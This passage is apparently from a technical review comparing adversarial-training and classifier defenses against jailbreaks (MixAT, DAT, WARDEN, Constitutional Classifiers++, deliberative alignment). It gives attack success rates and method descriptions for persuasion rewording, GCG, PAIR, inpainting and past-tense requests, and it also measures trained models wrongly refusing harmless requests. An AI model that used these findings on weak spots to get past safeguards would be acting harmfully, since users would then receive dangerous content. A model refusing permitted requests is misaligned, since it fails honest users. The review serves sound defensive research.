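PAP-AT, the simplest method in *MIXAT*, trains only on persuasive text. A language model rewords each harmful training request using one of the 40 techniques in the PAP catalogue, and the target model learns to reply "Sorry, I can't do that." PAP-AT picks the technique at random and doesn't search for the rewording most likely to get a harmful answer. The rewordings for a whole training run cost less than a dollar.

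On Zephyr-7B, PAP-AT cut PAP's success rate from 87.5% to 2.5%. It also cut the success rates of two attacks not used in training, TAP (from 85% to 5%) and PAIR (from 97.5% to 15%). But GCG still succeeded for 55% of requests and human-written templates for 57.5%, compared with 5% for each against the released CAT model. At least one attack succeeded against the PAP-AT model for 77.5% of requests, the same rate as for R2D2, which stops GCG but fails against PAP.

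Training on content therefore leaves gaps in coverage too. PAP-AT never trains the model on bluntly worded requests, so the model has not learned to refuse the blunt wording that GCG and the templates keep. Even with no attack, the model gave harmful answers to 17.5% of plain harmful requests.

PAP-AT protected Qwen2.5-32B poorly. PAP's success rate fell only from 60% to 35% and PAIR's from 97.5% to 92.5%, while AutoDAN's rose from 17.5% to 55%. *MIXAT* doesn't explain this. The model's size alone is an unlikely cause, because MixAT, which uses the same kind of rewordings, reduced PAP's success rate on this model to zero. The result comes from a single training run, which may have gone badly.

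### Shifting the embeddings of a rewording

Let R(x) be the set of persuasive rewordings of a request x, and let x + δ stand for x with its embeddings shifted by δ. The methods then differ in their perturbation sets:

- CAT: { x + δ, where δ is no longer than ε }
- PAP-AT: R(x)
- DualAT: every member of either of those two sets
- MixAT: { x′ + δ, where x′ is in R(x) and δ is no longer than ε }

A ten-token request might have a 130-token persuasive rewording. DualAT searches for harmful shifts at the ten positions of the plain request and, in separate batches, trains on the rewording as written. MixAT searches for shifts at all 130 positions of the rewording, so it can reach inputs that CAT can't reach at any radius. By default, only half of MixAT's batches start from rewordings, and the rest start from plain requests, as in CAT.

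The next table repeats the six-model averages from *MIXAT* given earlier for CAT and adds those for PAP-AT and MixAT. The last row gives the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the models answered, so higher is better there.

| | No added defense | CAT | PAP-AT | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | 65.8% | 35.0% | 10.8% | 1.3% |
| TAP | 73.3% | 51.3% | 31.7% | 5.4% |
| PAIR | 86.3% | 69.6% | 44.6% | 7.9% |
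| AutoDAN | 60.0% | 1.7% | 17.5% | 0% |
| Human templates | 97.1% | 7.5% | 55.8% | 2.5% |
| GCG | 68.3% | 15.8% | 60.0% | 15.4% |
| Any attack | 98.3% | 83.8% | 83.3% | 21.3% |
| XSTest answered | 98.1% | 55.8% | 86.6% | 52.7% |

With either CAT or PAP-AT, at least one attack still succeeds on about 83% of requests, but the two methods fail against different attacks. MixAT protects against most of what each method misses. The larger Zephyr test described earlier supports this. At least one attack succeeded on 6.7% of requests with MixAT, compared with 56.2% with CAT.

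The benefit depends on the model. At least one attack succeeded for 7.5% of requests on Qwen2.5-32B, 25% on Llama 3 and 52.5% on Mistral-7B, where PAIR and TAP still succeeded for about a quarter of requests. The abstract's figure of under 20% holds for four of the six models.

DualAT was trained and tested on only two of the models. Its any-attack rates were 22.5% on Zephyr and 37.5% on Llama 3, compared with 15% and 25% for MixAT. On Zephyr, the researchers also varied the proportion of rewordings from 10% to 90%, and MixAT did better than DualAT at eight of the nine settings. Shifting the embeddings of the rewordings therefore seems to protect models better than training on the two kinds of input separately.

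MixAT's standard training did not include TAP, PAIR, AutoDAN or GCG, but some of these attacks are closer to its training data than others. PAIR, for instance, shares some persuasion techniques with PAP, which MixAT does train on. GCG is a better test of how MixAT handles an unfamiliar attack, and MixAT did no better against it on average than CAT. Adding some GCG suffixes to the training cut GCG's success rate on Llama 3 from 22.5% to 2.5%, but raised the estimated training cost on Zephyr from about $11 to $80.

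### Keeping the attacks up to date

MixAT searches for new embedding shifts throughout training, as the model changes. When the researchers instead generated all the attacks in advance against the original model, the any-attack rate rose from 15% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 55% on Llama 3. PAIR's success rate on Llama 3 rose from 2.5% to 30%.

The shifts probably become outdated as the model's parameters change, because each one exploits the parameters the model had when the search found it. A fixed set of attack prompts is therefore a poor substitute for continuing the search. PAP's rewordings should not become outdated in this way, because PAP generates them without feedback from the target model.

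### The cost in refusals

MixAT refuses about as many harmless requests as CAT. On Llama 3, it answered 40% of XSTest's requests, compared with 98% for the original model. Three training runs on Zephyr that differed only in their random seed answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of harmless requests, though all three had an any-attack rate of 12.5%. A developer could therefore train several copies and keep the one that refuses the fewest harmless requests.

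Scores on MT-Bench, the conversation test, also fell. Llama 3's dropped from 73.3 to 55.6 out of 100, while its MMLU score fell by less than two points, so MMLU understates the damage, as it did with R2D2.

PAP-AT appears to cause much less over-refusal in the table, but XSTest may not detect the main kind it causes. XSTest consists mostly of short questions with alarming words, while PAP-AT teaches a model to refuse long requests that give reasons. Honest users who explain themselves are therefore the most likely to be wrongly refused. Neither PAP-AT nor MixAT deliberately pairs persuasive harmful requests with honest requests that give similar reasons, and *MIXAT* includes no test for this kind of over-refusal.

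### Sampling prompts for a harmful answer

Persuasion is only one way to reword a request. Inpainting, an attack that uses prompts written by a diffusion language model, succeeded for 77% of requests when Hu and colleagues tested it on the released Llama 3 model trained with MixAT and GCG. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), is meant to cover natural language more broadly by working backward from the answer.

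An ordinary language model writes from left to right. A diffusion language model starts from text with blanks and fills them in any order, so it can take a finished answer and write a prompt that would plausibly come before it. DAT uses one called LLaDA in five steps:

1. Take a harmful behavior from HarmBench's training set, with the opening of an answer that complies.
2. Keep the answer fixed and have LLaDA write 1,000 different prompts for it.
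3. Try each prompt on the model to be trained, score the replies for harmfulness and keep the 16 most effective prompts.
4. Search for shifts to the embeddings of each prompt that make the harmful answer more probable.
5. Update the model to make that answer less probable and a refusal more probable, with a penalty for changing its replies to harmless conversations.

This gives 1,600 prompts for 100 behaviors. The fourth step is CAT with an unlimited radius, so DAT resembles MixAT but uses LLaDA's prompts instead of persuasive ones.

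### What the theorem guarantees

Hu and colleagues prove that training on the diffusion model's prompts can stand in for training on real ones, provided that the two are similar enough. Let R_pop be the average robust loss over the prompts that really go with harmful answers, and R_diff the average over the prompts that the diffusion model writes for them. The theorem has two assumptions. The robust loss must always lie between −M and M. The total variation distance between the real and the generated prompts for a given answer, averaged over harmful answers, must be at most ε. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of prompts. Then

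|R_pop − R_diff| ≤ 2Mε

Suppose M is 5 and a tenth of the real prompts are in the past tense. The diffusion model never generates past-tense prompts but otherwise matches the real distribution. The distance is 0.1, so by the theorem the two averages differ by at most 1. If the trained model has a loss of 0.1 on every prompt the diffusion model generates and the maximum loss of 5 on past-tense prompts, R_diff is 0.1 and R_pop is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.59. The difference of 0.49 is within the bound, yet the trained model fails on every past-tense prompt. A small ε limits how common such failures are but does not rule them out.

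The theorem gives a reason to try the method, but it does not guarantee anything about the trained models. Hu and colleagues do not measure ε for LLaDA, and their training departs from the theorem in three other ways. They keep only the 16 most effective of 1,000 prompts, which changes the distribution the model trains on. The theorem assumes that harmful answers come from their real distribution, while the experiments use a fixed list of 100 behaviors. Finally, the logarithmic losses are unbounded. Clipping them would satisfy the theorem's first assumption, but Hu and colleagues removed CAT's cut-offs because this improved robustness.

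### How well DAT works

The tests used 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a different collection from the training set. "Repeated requests" means asking the plain question 1,000 times. An attack counts as successful if any attempt works.

| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Random character changes | Repeated requests | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no added defense | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
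| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, no added defense | 92% | 45% | 98% | 27% | 99% | 100% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, CAT | 9% | 14% | 11% | 0% | 92% | 93% | 54.4% |
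| Qwen2.5-14B, MixAT with GCG | 5% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 5% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 14% | 18% | 46.4% |

DAT's any-attack rates of 36% and 18% are less than half of MixAT's. The version trained on diffusion prompts without embedding shifts resisted inpainting better than DAT did, but random character changes succeeded against it for 88% of requests. As with PAP-AT, training on varied content did not protect the model against changes in form, so DAT needs the embedding search as well.

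After DAT, Llama 3 answered 20 percentage points fewer XSTest requests than the original model, and Qwen answered 28 points fewer. CAT reduced Llama 3's rate by the same amount as DAT. These XSTest figures are not comparable with those in *MIXAT*, where the undefended Llama 3 answered 98%.

DAT's whole advantage over MixAT comes from inpainting, the attack that resembles DAT's own training prompts. Hu and colleagues do not report an any-attack rate without inpainting, but the table gives bounds for it. The rate must be at least the highest success rate among the remaining attacks and at most the sum of their rates. On Llama 3, it is therefore between 4% and 10% for MixAT with GCG and between 8% and 18% for DAT. On Qwen, the ranges are 5% to 7% and 5% to 8%, so DAT would have no clear advantage on either model without inpainting.

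Inpainting also had more chances to succeed than PAIR, drawing on 1,024 prompts while PAIR had 20 steps in a single conversation. PAIR succeeded for only 30% of requests on the undefended Llama 3, compared with 67.5% in *MIXAT*, so it was a mild test here of resistance to adaptive rewriting.

Inpainting is still an important attack. Its prompts transfer well between models, and MixAT's failure against it shows that training on persuasion doesn't cover every kind of fluent rewording. Hu and colleagues attribute the failure to MixAT's reliance on model-specific attacks such as GCG. That explanation is doubtful, because GCG suffixes make up only a tenth of this version's adversarial training mix and persuasive rewordings nearly half. More likely, MixAT failed because its training included no prompts like LLaDA's.

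### Does broader coverage explain the gain?

Two experiments examine why DAT works. In the first, mentioned earlier, using 16 prompts per behavior instead of one cut inpainting's success rate from 54% to 22%, while XSTest compliance stayed at around 40%. Inpainting's success rate against DAT was 32% in the main comparison, which also used 16 prompts per behavior. The DAT model in that comparison answered more of XSTest's requests, which may account for the difference.

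In the second experiment, the researchers trained a model on the 16 least effective prompts per behavior instead of the 16 most effective. Inpainting then succeeded for 61% of requests, worse than the 54% for a model trained on a single effective prompt per behavior. The quality of the prompts therefore matters more than their number. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes an earlier defense, similarly advises developers to check that generated attacks work on a model without safeguards, because poor attack examples can make a safety classifier worse.

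The second result fits the coverage explanation less well than it seems to. DAT selects effective prompts by testing them on the model it is about to train, which makes the process a search for that model's weaknesses as much as a sample of natural language. The experiments do not separate the effects of the two.

The main results and appendices include no tests of DAT against PAP or on past-tense, translated or culturally adapted requests. PAIR is the only attack in the suite in which a second model rewrites the request to persuade the target. DAT may well help against some of the untested attacks, since LLaDA's prompts are more varied than those produced by GCG or random character changes. The code and models are public, so other researchers could run the past-tense test on DAT and CAT models without new training.

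### Giving hard examples more weight

WARDEN, the method in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, keeps the training examples but changes how much weight each one gets. CAT and MixAT average the losses of the examples in a batch, while WARDEN gives an example with loss L a weight proportional to exp(L / τ). A smaller τ puts more weight on the examples with the highest loss.

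Suppose three examples in a batch have a loss of 0 and the fourth has a loss of 2. In an ordinary average, the fourth has a weight of 25%. With τ = 1, its weight is e² / (3 + e²), or 71%, but with τ = 10 it is only 29%. WARDEN adjusts τ during training, and the version that recalculates it at every step did best in a comparison on Mistral-7B.

This helped most where the original method was weak. On Mistral-7B trained with CAPO, the average success rate over four attacks fell from 44.1% to 20.6%, while the share of harmless commands the model answered barely changed. Adding WARDEN to MixAT on Llama 3 cut GCG's success rate from 12.5% to 5%. However, some versions also made the model refuse more harmless commands. One cut all four success rates on a CAT-trained Llama 3 to zero, but the share of harmless commands the model answered fell from 100% to 65%.

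The four tests were plain requests, human-written templates, AutoDAN and GCG, all of which leave the harmful request in the prompt. CAT already resists most of these, and the paper reports no results for PAP, TAP or PAIR. The mathematics gives little reason to expect a large gain against those three. WARDEN minimizes the worst average loss over all reweightings within a certain distance of the training data, and that distance is infinite for any distribution that includes an example outside the data, so a persuasive request missing from training keeps a weight of zero. The paper states that reweighting does not guarantee protection against substantially different attacks.

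### Classifiers trained from written rules

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and train a separate classifier to block harmful exchanges. They write rules defining harmful content, have language models generate example conversations from those rules, and train the classifier on the examples. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes such a system at Anthropic for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Unlike the filters that Pratap and colleagues audited, which look for odd text, this system looks for harmful content.

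The system uses a small probe to read Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations while the model writes, and the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The classifier reads the answer together with the request, which makes it harder for an attacker to hide harm in coded language. The final decision combines the scores from the probe and the classifier. During a month of real use, the system flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for the version in the 2025 paper.

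Cunningham and colleagues had testers spend roughly 1,700 hours attacking it, in about 198,000 attempts. The testers found one serious weakness, defined as an attack strategy that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. No strategy worked on all eight. They could invent any attack they liked, including persuasion, so this was a broader test than a fixed suite of algorithms.

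| System | Attempts | Serious weaknesses found | Weaknesses per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Single classifier that reads request and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage classifiers, no probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The counts are too small to rank the newer systems. Even at the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 weaknesses on average, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Expert attackers outside the bounty program also found strategies against the two-stage system without the probe that worked on all the questions, though this took great effort and automated tools.

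A separate test used about 7,000 attacks by people whose attempts were not in the training data. The best probe, used alone, missed about 1.4% of them. Holding out people is stricter than holding out individual prompts, but different people may still use the same methods.

The low refusal rate does not show that classifiers have solved the over-refusal problem that affects MixAT and DAT, because very little ordinary traffic concerns weapons of mass destruction, while every XSTest request is designed to look harmful. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the external classifiers did. Weapons of mass destruction are an unusually suitable subject for rules, because the most detailed answers about them are dangerous almost regardless of who asks, whereas the danger of answers about fraud, medicine and security testing depends more on the user's purpose.

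### Reasoning about a policy

A model can also learn to apply written rules. In deliberative alignment, the developer gives a strong reasoning model a harmful or harmless request together with the relevant safety policy. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a grader filters the results. The developer then trains another model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the request alone, so it has to recall the policy.

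*Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* (2025) trains models on answers that first summarize what the user wants, then check it against eight categories of harm, and only then refuse. In principle, this suits content-level attacks better than a fixed refusal does, because a summary that leaves out the flattery or the claimed authority would let the model judge the underlying request. It should also make it easier for the model to answer an honest request that only resembles a harmful one.

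The early evidence was encouraging but limited. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) found that adding relevant guidelines lowered PAIR's success rate, although the best alternatives did better on some attacks absent from training. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that training a model to reason about harmless problems can lead it to generate justifications for complying with requests it would otherwise refuse, and that including a small amount of safety reasoning in the training data largely corrects this.

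A broader comparison, *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026), found less favorable results. It applied six training methods to four open reasoning models and tested the resulting models on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts. One method, STAR-1, trains on 1,000 examples of reasoning about written policies, and the other five teach safety reasoning in different ways. The table gives the results for two of the models.

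| Training | Qwen3-8B: harmful prompts answered | Qwen3-8B: harmless prompts refused | GPT-OSS-20B: harmful prompts answered | GPT-OSS-20B: harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 86.9% | 6.0% | 26.5% | 44.9% |
| STAR-1 | 41.0% | 45.5% | 71.7% | 14.8% |
| SafeKey | 56.3% | 28.0% | 71.0% | 19.4% |
| R1-ACT | 57.0% | 37.8% | 54.6% | 46.7% |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9% | 44.6% | 18.8% | 52.3% |
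| RAPO | 34.7% | 35.0% | 44.0% | 67.5% |
| STAIR | 53.8% | 45.3% | 26.4% | 68.6% |

No method improved both figures on either model. All six made Qwen refuse more requests of every kind, as adversarial training does. STAR-1 made GPT-OSS refuse fewer requests of every kind, perhaps because its 1,000 examples overwrote some of the caution that OpenAI had trained into the model.

Ri and colleagues also found that the written reasoning often has little effect on the decision. They trained a simple classifier on each original model's activations at the first token of its reasoning. It predicted with 76% to 88% balanced accuracy, depending on the model, whether the model would eventually refuse. Once a model had written a fifth of its reasoning, regenerating the rest rarely changed the outcome. When the text swung between favoring refusal and favoring compliance, 71% to 92% of the swings had no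 significant effect on the answer.

An early decision can still be right, since many requests are easy to judge. But early decisions weaken the argument that a model will recognize a persuasive framing because it can reason before answering. They are also consistent with the o1 results on past-tense requests described earlier. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) similarly reports that impairing a model's reasoning hardly changed its safety behavior, which suggests that its refusals did not depend on reasoning.

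*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) tested models trained on policy reasoning against three collections of harmful prompts that did not overlap with the training data. The models had learned the style of reasoning but still gave some unsafe answers, and the unsafe answers resembled the original model's internal representations more than the safe answers did. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each prompt, many prompts that had produced an unsafe answer produced a safe one more than half the time.

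Pathmanathan and Huang used this pattern to choose the one of the eight answers least similar to the original model. In relative terms, attack success rates fell by 28% to 35% on average, and the models' scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by 8% to 11%. They conclude that the unsafe behavior comes from the original model, and that learning to reason about the policy hid it but did not remove it.
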